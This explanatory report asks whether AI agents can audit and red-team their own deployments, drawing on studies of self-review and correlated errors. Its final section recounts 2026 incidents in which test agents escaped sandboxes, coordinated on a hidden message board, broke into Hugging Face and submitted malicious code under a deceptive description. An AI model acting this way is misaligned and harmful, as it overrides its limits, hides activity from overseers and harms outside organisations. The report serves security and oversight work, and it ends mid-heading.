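# Can AI agents reliably audit and red-team the security of their own deployments?

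## What a security self-audit is and how to judge it

A security self-audit is an assessment in which an AI agent looks for security flaws in the system it runs on. An agent here is a language model that acts through tools, such as running commands, editing files or calling other services. Companies let agents work on real machines with real passwords within reach, so they restrict what the agents can do, and somebody has to check that the restrictions work. The agent is already in place, so asking it to check takes little effort. How far to trust its answer depends on whether it can find real flaws and, separately, whether a report of no flaws is evidence that the system is secure.

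Developers who run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a laptop sometimes ask it to check its own credentials, permissions and sandbox (the isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach). *AI Agent Guardrails Audit* (Macomber, 2026), a security consultant's blog post, gives readers a prompt that has Claude Code scan the local setup and list what is exposed.

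Suppose an agent runs a shell command to open a file of keys, the operating system blocks it, and the agent reports that the sandbox protects the developer's secrets. That conclusion may be false even though the command was blocked. According to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a help page from August 2026, Claude Code can reach the same files in two ways. Shell commands run inside the operating system's sandbox, while the program's built-in file tools run outside it and are governed by a separate list of permission rules. A control on one does not automatically cover the other, so the built-in tools may still be able to read the keys. The university says the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads, as the agent does here.

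### What there is to check

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, describes an agent as a loop. The model observes the current state, such as a scanner's output, selects an action, and reasons about the result before selecting the next. The model itself only produces text. The software around it carries out each action and controls what the model can reach. An agent's deployment environment is everything around the model that sets those limits: sandbox, permissions, credentials, tools, network and logs.

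*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the security controls for Codex, the company's coding agent. The sandbox sets where Codex can write, whether it can reach the network and which folders stay protected. A network policy allows expected destinations, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The operating system's secure store holds login credentials. Rules determine which shell commands run freely, which need approval and which are blocked. Administrators can impose requirements that users cannot override. Logs record the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool call results and what the network filter allowed or denied.

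Approvals and sandboxes are easy to confuse. OpenAI's documentation for Codex distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which sets when it must stop and ask. Anthropic's developer guidance makes the same distinction, describing one control as "a permission gate, not a sandbox". An auditor who sees a request for approval before every risky write knows that the gate works, but not whether anything would stop a write that bypassed it. The approver may also be a model. In a Codex mode called Auto-review, a second agent reads the planned action and recent context and can approve low-risk requests without interrupting the user, so auditing that deployment partly means auditing another agent.

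Checking an agent's components one at a time can miss flaws in how they work together, because the components "can each be correct and the agent still be unsafe". *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, a 2026 source-code audit, examines the agent runtime, the code that turns a model's reply into a tool call, checks the permission and passes the call on. A fault there can cancel a guarantee that the sandbox or the model seemed to provide. The runtime also has access to the shell, the files and the user's stored credentials, so a single missing check can let untrusted text trigger a privileged action. This complicates a self-audit, because every command the agent issues and every answer it gets back passes through the code it is auditing.

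### Audits, penetration tests and red-team exercises

In a configuration audit, the assessor compares a system's settings with a checklist or policy. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) point out in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that some settings are visible only with administrator privileges. A well-built sandbox would deny an agent those privileges. The operator would then have to limit the audit to the settings the agent can see, loosen the sandbox for the audit, or give a copy of the settings to a model running elsewhere.

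A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system in order to find its flaws. Most look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would. Scarfone and colleagues think testing gives a more accurate picture of an organisation's security than examining its policies and configuration does, but they also list its limits. Testers run out of time and avoid techniques that might damage the system, while attackers have neither constraint. Testing is therefore less likely than examination to find weaknesses in policy and configuration. In the laptop case, the agent ran a test when it would have learned more by reading the permission rules.

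A red team is a group of people or agents who play the attacker against a system with its owner's consent. Red-team exercises test more than penetration tests do. The US government's security control for them, reproduced on the website ATO Pathways, covers an organisation's ability to defend itself and allows for tricking staff as well as attacking machines. CIS, the Center for Internet Security, says the exercises cover the full range of an organisation's policies, processes and defences. A red-team exercise can therefore show whether anybody notices the intruder. An agent told to "red-team" its own sandbox is usually doing something closer to a penetration test, because nobody is testing the people who read the logs.

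### Degrees of self-testing

A self-audit is a security review of a deployment by the same model that set it up, either in the same session or in a fresh one. In the same session, the agent still has the whole conversation in its context, including any assumptions it made during setup. A fresh session removes those assumptions but leaves the ones that come from training.

Another model from the same developer comes from a different training run, though probably one that used much the same data and methods. The developer's own staff share no training with the model, but they have the same employer as the people who built it. Testing by either the other model or the staff is "developer self-testing". An outside party has the least connection to the model, and Scarfone and colleagues value outsiders for an independent view that internal assessors may be unable to provide.

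Cross-model review, or review by a different model, usually from another developer, is hard to place on this scale. An operator who has a rival company's model check the configuration gets a tester with different training, but the same operator still writes the prompt, sets the scope and decides what to do with the answer. The operator is also often a different party from the model's developer. On the laptop, Anthropic supplied the model and the program around it, and the software developer who uses them chose the permission rules. An audit can be wrong about either party's work.

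### Findings and clean reports

Recall is the share of existing flaws that a tester finds. Precision is the share of a tester's reported flaws that are real. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, measured both for a rule-based scanner they wrote for agent deployments, using 22 samples of agent code and configuration that contained 42 known flaws. The scanner found 40 flaws and raised 6 false alarms, for a recall of 95% (40 of 42) and a precision of 87% (40 of 46). Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, raised no false alarms but found only 10 and 11 of the flaws. An operator who looked only at their precision would not see that each missed about three quarters of the flaws.

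Zhang and colleagues could calculate recall because they had a list of every flaw in the samples. They wrote both the list and the tool they were testing, so the 95% may be somewhat too high. An operator of a live deployment has no such list. The operator can estimate precision by checking each finding, but has no comparable way to estimate recall.

Anyone can check a reported flaw by following the steps to reproduce it and seeing whether, for example, a protected file opens. Scarfone and colleagues say the objective of this kind of testing is "to prove that a vulnerability exists", and that proof holds no matter who supplied it, so even an untrustworthy tester can report a real flaw. A clean report, meaning one that reports no serious flaw, contains nothing comparable to reproduce. Readers have to trust that the tester would have found a serious flaw if there had been one, and would then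 have reported it.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, generalizes this asymmetry. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure, because security is a claim about a future with no end date. Herley's argument also implies that nobody can refute a bare statement that something is insecure, so a finding is conclusive only when it comes with a demonstration. If an audit merely lists things that "could be hardened", nobody can check those items. Herley argues that such advice accumulates because new information can justify adding a precaution but never removing one.

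A partial solution, which Herley also discusses, is to replace "secure" with a list of stated goals. For example, a person can observe whether an agent can open four named files by either of its two paths, and a second tester can repeat the check. A clean report against such a list is more useful than a general claim that the system is secure, but it doesn't cover routes that nobody thought to list.

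Another way to judge an audit is to read the record of what the tester tried, because a clean report is stronger evidence after two hours of varied attempts than after a single refused command. Research on this is thin. Nie and colleagues conclude that researchers have built security agents that can act, but have not yet firmly limited what those agents may do or made their actions auditable.

### What a clean report is worth

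Suppose that half of all deployments have a serious flaw, and that a tester catches 80% of these flaws with no false alarms. Out of 100 deployments, the tester catches 40 of the 50 flawed ones and passes the other 10 as clean, along with the 50 sound ones. Of the 60 clean reports, 10 are wrong, so a deployment with a clean report still has about a 17% chance of a serious flaw (10 / 60). That is lower than the 50% the operator started with, but still too high to trust the deployment with production passwords.

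With a recall of 50%, the tester misses 25 flawed deployments and the chance is 25 in 75, or 33%. With 95% it falls to just under 5%. In general, if *p* is the share of deployments with a serious flaw and *r* is the recall, the chance that a deployment with a clean report is flawed is *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)]. The starting share matters a great deal:

| Share of deployments with a serious flaw | Recall 50% | Recall 80% | Recall 95% |
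|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% | under 1% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| 90% | 82% | 64% | 31% |

In the bottom row, even a very good tester leaves the operator with a nearly one in three chance of a serious flaw. False alarms also make clean reports slightly less reliable. If the 80% tester wrongly flagged a fifth of the sound deployments, only 40 sound ones would pass, and the chance of a serious flaw after a clean report would rise from 17% to 20%.

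A second tester helps to the extent that it misses different flaws from the first. Suppose it also has a recall of 80% and its misses are independent of the first tester's. It catches 8 of the 10 flawed deployments that got through, leaving 2 among the 52 that passed both tests, or about 4%. If it misses exactly what the first one missed, the figure stays at 17%, and more runs by the same kind of tester will not lower it.

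### Three threats to reliability

That last case is a shared blind spot, a kind of flaw that both the tester and the system's maker or operator tend to miss. Tools that don't use language models can share one too. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, neither Semgrep nor Bandit caught any of the flaws in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Both would have given a clean report to a deployment whose only flaws were of that kind. There is more reason to expect shared blind spots when one model both writes and audits the configuration, and experiments have measured how much models miss when they review their own code.

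A tester with a conflict of interest may find a flaw and still leave it out of the report. If a tester finds 95% of flaws but omits a fifth of those it finds, its effective recall is 76%, and a clean report leaves a 19% chance of a flaw instead of 5%. Scarfone and colleagues warn against having one person both conduct a formal assessment and take responsibility for fixing what it finds, which is roughly what a developer asks for with "audit this and fix it". An agent can also have a use for the flaw. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation of this situation, in which the agent gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Training that rewards finished tasks could also favour reports that omit such a flaw. Self-preference, a model's tendency to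 rate its own output above equally good output from others, is a milder bias that can occur even when the agent has no use for a flaw.

The auditor may also be compromised. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent then obeys as an instruction. An auditing agent has to read configuration files, logs and tool descriptions, and an intruder may have written any of them. *AgentLens*, a 2026 method for auditing agents before deployment, assumes a trusted auditor and an uncompromised auditing environment. That assumption is fair for an in-house engineer at a separate machine, but not for a self-audit, which has to establish whether the environment is sound. Scarfone and colleagues dealt with an older version of this problem in tools that detect altered files by comparing them with a stored reference. They advised keeping the reference offline so that an intruder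 could not change it to match the altered files.

Recall can also vary between deployments because the tester may be compromised in some of them. A tester may catch 80% of flaws on average but almost none where an attacker has already used a flaw to take control of it. In those deployments, a clean report is almost no evidence that the deployment is secure.

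## Experiments on models that review their own work

A second review is worth less if it tends to miss the same flaws as the first. If two reviewers each miss 30% of the flaws, together they miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3) when their misses are independent, but 30% when they miss exactly the same flaws.

Most real pairs of reviewers fall between missing flaws independently and missing the same ones. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of the flaws, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, then both miss a share *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*). With *m* at 0.3 and *ρ* at 0.5, both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5% of the flaws, more than twice the 9% for independent reviewers. The last column of the table assumes that half of all deployments have one serious flaw and that neither reviewer raises false alarms.

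| Correlation between misses | Flaws that both miss | Chance of a flaw after two clean reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 16% |
| 1 | 30% | 23% |

Two reviewers with nothing in common can still tend to miss the same flaws, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half the flaws are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of those, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 50%. Each reviewer misses 30% overall, so both would miss 9% of all flaws if their misses were uncorrelated. Instead, both miss 1% of the easy flaws and 25% of the hard ones, which averages to 13%. Shared training would raise the figure further, and two copies of one model share all of their training.

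### Programs that fail together

Engineers ran into this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability assumes that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on a million more.

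Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. If programs with these failure rates failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 cases. This happened on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight programs failed. Similar teaching doesn't explain the excess, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined all involved programs from both universities. In one of these faults, more than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line but forgot one of the two angles at which they do.

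About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and testing may remove the faults that only one programmer would make and leave the ones that many would make. If so, a security auditor is at a disadvantage, because the author has usually tested the system already and the remaining flaws are disproportionately the shared ones.

Knight and Leveson's experiment used one small problem. Strong criticism from advocates of N-version programming led them to publish *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A follow-up by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop the software would do little to reduce the faults that cause correlated failures.

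In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents in place of students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. If the programs had failed independently, 115 joint failures would have been expected in a million cases, but there were 429. Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. There were 158 pairs in which the two programs came from different tools and had each failed at least once, and in 87 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

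Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Some of that drop came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the single-program average would have been about 173.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared code from 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five versions delivered 43% to 44% of the improvement expected if the versions had failed independently. When one model had written all the versions, the figure was under 30%.

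### How alike language models err

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' mistakes, covering more than 350 models. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

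Models from the same developer made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different developers. This weakens the case that better models will give better second opinions. Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same one.

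The 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it isn't the correlation *ρ* in the formula above. Some wrong options may also be tempting to anyone. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them.

Security flaws seem to follow the same pattern. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models write programs for 899 tasks with security tests. The choice of task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, while the choice of model explained only 6%. For 86% of the insecure programs, the same model's other samples for that task were all insecure too, so asking again would rarely have produced a safe version.

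Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini the same three tasks and found 9 of 17 kinds of flaw in code from all three assistants. This is weak evidence because Claude Code, which reviewed the code, was limited to five findings per script and reported exactly five for each of the nine scripts. Some apparent differences and similarities may therefore come from which flaws it listed.

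### Writing a flaw and catching it

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) tested whether models overlook security flaws in code they wrote themselves. They had five models write code for 50 security-sensitive tasks, then checked the 250 results with a tool from their own company, Cobalt AI. For some flaws, the tool can calculate an input that triggers the fault, which proves that the flaw is real. Blain and Noiseux gave 89 pieces of code with proven flaws back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models caught the flaws in 70 of the 89 (78.7%).

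Mistral Large caught all 17 of its own flaws and GPT-4o caught 12 of 18. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell in between. Newer models have superseded all of these except possibly Mistral Large, so the results are weak evidence of what a current model would catch.

All 89 pieces of code had a flaw. Blain and Noiseux report no control group of safe code, so we can't tell how often the models would have flagged safe code as vulnerable. Mistral Large scored 100%, but a model that called all code vulnerable would get the same score. If a model flagged 79% of safe code as well as 79% of flawed code, its reviews would not help distinguish the two.

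Of the 250 original pieces of code, 90 (36%) had a proven flaw. A reviewer that caught 78.7% of those would miss the rest, which make up about 8% of all the code. Even on the generous assumption that it raised no false alarms and passed all of the 64% without a proven flaw, about 11% of the code that passed review would still have one.

The models had written these flaws themselves, yet they later caught most of them. Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models have the knowledge to recognise the flaws but don't apply it while writing. Their tool flagged proven or suspected flaws in 64.8% of the 250 pieces of code. (The paper also gives a figure of 55.8%, which is for a larger set of code by seven models.) When they instructed the models to follow security best practice while writing, the rate fell only to 60.8%.

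The request is probably part of the explanation. A model asked to write a function can produce one that works without considering hostile inputs, whereas a model asked to review code is told to look for vulnerabilities and given finished code to search. An agent that configured a sandbox badly may therefore still find the mistake when asked to look for it.

### Self-review without outside help

Models that reason at length before answering could in principle review their work without a separate request. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that such models usually draft the program within their reasoning and then reason some more, which gives them a chance to reread it. The study tested six open-weight (downloadable) models: Kimi-K3, MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and one version each of Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. Depending on the model, 13% to 36% of the working programs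 failed security tests on one benchmark, and 43% to 61% failed on another.

In one run, the Qwen model correctly listed the characters that a check on web addresses should reject. A few paragraphs later, it drafted a check that left some of them out, reread the draft, concluded that it was sufficient and delivered it.

Han and colleagues then reran the tasks on which the Qwen and Gemma models had delivered insecure code, adding an instruction to reread the draft and fix any weaknesses. The share of runs that delivered insecure code fell from 79–92% to 19–30%. This improvement was much larger than the four points that Blain and Noiseux got from asking for secure code. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but telling a model to review its code may well help more than a general reminder to be careful.

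A reading of all 187 runs that were still insecure showed that in 28% of them the self-review looked at unrelated risks and missed the flaw. In the other 72%, the model identified the potential vulnerability in its reasoning but delivered insecure code anyway. Sometimes its fix was incomplete, and sometimes it declined to add one because nobody had asked for it or because some other layer of the system was supposedly responsible. Relying on another layer in this way would be especially damaging in a deployment audit, which is supposed to check whether that layer provides any protection.

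These coding tasks show that a model can know about a risk and still not act on it. In most of these cases, someone who read only the final output would think the model didn't know about the risk. Because the tasks asked for code, they don't show that a model asked for an audit report would leave out what it had found.

Unaided review works some of the time. Han and colleagues also ran a scanner over the drafts, and it raised 70 alarms in runs that ended with secure code. Manual inspection showed that 45 of these were real flaws, which the model had later repaired without help. When the scanner interrupted the Qwen and Gemma models with a warning that named the flaw, insecure deliveries fell to 3% or less. But the scanner's rules came from flaws in the same set of tasks, and rules built from half of the tasks caught only 7% of the flaws in the other half. The models were good at repairing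 flaws that something else had found, which is easier than finding them.

### A fresh session or a different model

The most detailed comparison of reviewers is *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, it then planted 150 errors, five in each artifact. These were general errors, such as wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions, and Song did not design them as security flaws. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the artifacts in 900 sessions under ten conditions. Newer models have superseded all four.

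Song scored the reviews mainly by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number and is high only when both are high. The table gives six of the ten conditions. In all six, the prompt contained the artifact but not the request that had produced it, although in the two same-session conditions the reviewer still had the original conversation in context.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
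|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Opus 4.6, same session, second pass | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Opus 4.6, fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

Moving the review to a fresh session raised F1 from 27.1% to 28.6%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The gain came from fewer false alarms, while recall fell slightly, so a clean report from a fresh session was not measurably more trustworthy. Asking for a second pass in the same conversation seems to have made the results worse. It was the only one of the ten conditions that differed significantly from the fresh session, and it scored lower. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, but its lead over the fresh session wasn't significant either.

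Song also measured the overlap between pairs of reviews, meaning the percentage of the errors found by at least one review that were found by both. Two fresh-session reviews by Opus 4.6 overlapped by 52%, and a fresh-session and a same-session review by Opus overlapped by 60%. Opus overlapped with GPT-5.4 by 46% and with Gemini 2.5 Flash by 37%. Changing the model made more difference to which errors were found than changing the session, which had little visible effect.

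The effect is clearest in pairs of reviews. One fresh-session review by Opus found 56 of the 150 errors. Adding a second Opus review raised the total to 64 (42.7%), while adding a GPT-5.4 review instead raised it to 85 (56.7%), a significant difference. Opus and GPT-5.4 still shared more misses than they would have if their misses were independent (65 rather than about 54), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3.

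Song cautions that GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer for these artifacts, which the experiment can't separate from its being a different model. On the artifacts where no session had failed, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not significant. The 56.7% is also the best result among the available combinations of runs. Mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Opus reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

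Song dropped one of the three same-session runs because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the record files, so the model may not have produced them. Including that run would lower same-session F1 to 24.5% and nearly triple the fresh session's measured advantage. The other records of Opus reviews don't include the raw output, so nobody can check them the same way. The scoring program matched keywords against Korean descriptions, but many of the Opus reviews were in English, which may have lowered Opus's scores.

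GPT-5.4, the outside reviewer, did less well on code. At its best, it had an F1 of 37.2% on the ten code artifacts, against 40.7% for the fresh Opus session. Song also repeated the comparison of mixed and same-model pairs on an older public set of error-detection results and found no detectable difference.

*SPLASH* separately tests the effect of an auditor's capability against that of its difference from the model that wrote the code. Rahman and colleagues gave an auditing model up to six working programs for one task, some secure and some not. They measured how much less likely the auditor was to reproduce each program in a security review than in a style review, and selected the program with the smallest drop. Models auditing their own code selected a secure program 67.5% of the time, compared with 74.3% for a fixed auditor, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and 54% for random choice.

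Most of that gap seems to come from differences in capability. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a very small model, did slightly worse than chance on its own code (50%), while the fixed auditor did far better on the same programs (84%). DeepSeek-Coder-33B, which is about the auditor's size, scored 74% on its own code, and the auditor scored 77%. An operator choosing a reviewer should probably consider how good it is before considering who made it.

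All of these auditors are older models, and newer models write code with fewer flaws. On 80 of the tasks, 6% of the working programs by Claude Opus 5 were insecure, as were 8% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol. The flaws that remained tended to recur when the model tried the same task again.

### The case for agent reviewers

This evidence doesn't settle whether agents are worse reviewers than the people they would replace. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), a position paper with no new experiment, argues that agents are already good enough to end mandatory human review for most routine changes. Monperrus argues that they can serve every purpose of review, including finding defects and enforcing conventions, at lower cost. An agent can read the whole file, its tests and its history, whereas a human usually reads only the changed lines. Humans also can't keep up with the amount of code that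 agents now write, so their approval becomes a formality.

The point that human review can become a formality is more persuasive. A person who approves whatever looks plausible and passes the tests isn't an independent check, however skilled. But this is an argument against careless human review, and an agent that replaced a careless reviewer could be just as undiscriminating.

Monperrus raises two objections that apply to self-audits. First, a model that is unsure about a change may silently approve it, whereas a human would usually voice the doubt. Second, if models from one family both write and review the code, they may share blind spots, so the reviewer misses the flaws the writer tends to produce. This can happen even if the models don't favour their own work. Monperrus proposes using models that specialise in security and requiring several reviewers, perhaps built on different models,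 to agree before a change goes through.

As a rough estimate, if each reviewer misses 30% of flaws and the correlation between their misses is 0.3, as in Song's best pair, both miss about 15%. Adding the second reviewer therefore halves the misses, though independent reviewers would both miss only 9%. Requiring every reviewer to approve a change also lets any one of them block it by mistake. In Song's experiment, about 70% of findings matched no planted error. Some of those may have been real errors that Song hadn't planted, but someone would have had to read them all to find out.

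### From code to deployments

In these experiments, the reviewer received code that contained the flaw. An agent auditing its own deployment has to find the relevant settings first, and it can't catch a flaw in a file it never opens or isn't allowed to read. On the laptop where shell commands and file tools follow separate rules, each set of rules can look sensible on its own, even though the combination is flawed. A high score for finding overflow errors in short functions is poor evidence that a model would notice that kind of flaw.

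The researchers also knew at least some of the right answers, because they had proven the flaws, planted them or written tests for them. None of these experiments includes a set of misconfigured sandboxes with known flaws, so 78.7% isn't the recall of a deployment audit. The true figure could be higher, because an agent in a live system can try to open a forbidden file and see what happens, as mixed-model testing agents have been able to do on a live network. A reviewer who only reads code has to reason about what it would do.

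The finding about correlated misses probably transfers better, since its explanation isn't specific to code. Some of the shared failures that Ron and colleagues found came from an ambiguous passage in the specification that every program had to follow. The operator's prompt has the same role in an audit. If the operator asks about the sandbox but doesn't mention stored credentials, a second model given the same prompt may well leave out the credentials too.

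An empty report from a code review is also ambiguous. In a small side study, Song had three models audit two real C libraries for security, with prompts that asked them to think as an attacker, a defender or an architect. One model reported nothing on the smaller library under two of the three prompts, though it otherwise worked normally. Song could not determine whether the library had no flaws to find, the model had missed them, or the output had failed.

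## The 2026 containment failures and who noticed them

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed containment failures in which agents under test had acted against real outside organisations.

The agents were taking cybersecurity tests, and the testers had turned off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The incidents show how long a security hole can stay open while the people responsible believe it is closed, and what finally alerts them. They don't measure how well agents audit, because nobody had asked the agents to audit anything.

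### Early warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet access. The weak point was a shared server inside OpenAI's research network, from which the agents could fetch software packages.

OpenAI's technical report traces the containment failures to training runs in May. Agents began leaving each other notes on the server on 12 May, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the server as a message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the responders worked out that agents were using the server to exchange messages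 and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents kept using the server so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. Responders found the administrator-level compromise the next day. They rebuilt the server, blocked the flaws they knew of and let testing resume on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders of incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered.

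On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. About 35 hours later, agents reached the public internet through the same server, using a different and previously unknown flaw. Anyone who had treated the three failed attempts as a test of the repair would have wrongly reported that the server was secure.

OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. It doesn't specify which, but the likely candidates are the sighting in May, the alert in June and the compromise found on 5 July. In June, the responders had a correct finding and still let the run continue. A self-audit would have given the same people the same finding, so better detection might not have changed the outcome.

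### Who detected the Hugging Face intrusion

Agents that had reached the internet looked for material that would help them pass the test. They guessed that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might have some. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of its production workers, which process users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company detected an intrusion by AI agents, though it did not know whose agents they were. Its monitoring uses a language model to sort real security signals from noise, and a combination of those signals exposed the intrusion. Analysis agents then reconstructed events from a log of more than 17,000 entries. Safety filters on commercial models had blocked the attack data, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2,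 on its own machines.

Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the first action came on 9 July and the last about four and a half days later, on 13 July, after the security team had cut the attackers' network access.

OpenAI learned of the intrusion from the public disclosure. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later its own monitoring raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems, activity that OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them, but it had already replaced two. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental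 attack*, identifies this exchange on 20 July as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

Hugging Face and OpenAI both correctly say they detected the activity, but they detected different attacks. Hugging Face detected the break-in to its own systems. OpenAI detected a later attack on itself, and did not learn that its own agents were involved in the break-in until a week after it had ended. However, OpenAI had seen warning signs before Hugging Face had anything to detect.

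More than a thousand agents were using the message board by then. In OpenAI's account, every detection came from a monitoring tool or a member of staff, so the agents' knowledge of the hole did not help the people who needed it. AI did help the victim, through a separate system working for it with access to its logs.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim concerns a known incident, and the alert would have helped only if the people who received it had acted on it.

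### Outside investigators at OpenAI

Three outsiders then examined the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

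The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from its last week. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the report notes it.

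The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well OpenAI had investigated. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and that checking its claims was out of scope. OpenAI says it brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But only OpenAI has given a public account of who saw which warning and why the run continued in June.

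The investigators' findings also depended on which transcripts they could access. They began with about 285 that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simpler and broader search. They revised and expanded their report significantly based on the new material.

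This time they could check how much their transcripts missed. They picked 100 random messages from a separate copy of the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Few audits have a second record that allows such a check, and here both records came from OpenAI.

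The investigators could not question the unreleased model that made up about 95% of the agents in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made up the rest and also did most of the analysis, because three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days. It overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart, and an analysis agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent was being deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description. METR noticed no lies by GPT-5.6 Sol, but says it might have missed them.

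METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says this concern influenced judgment calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

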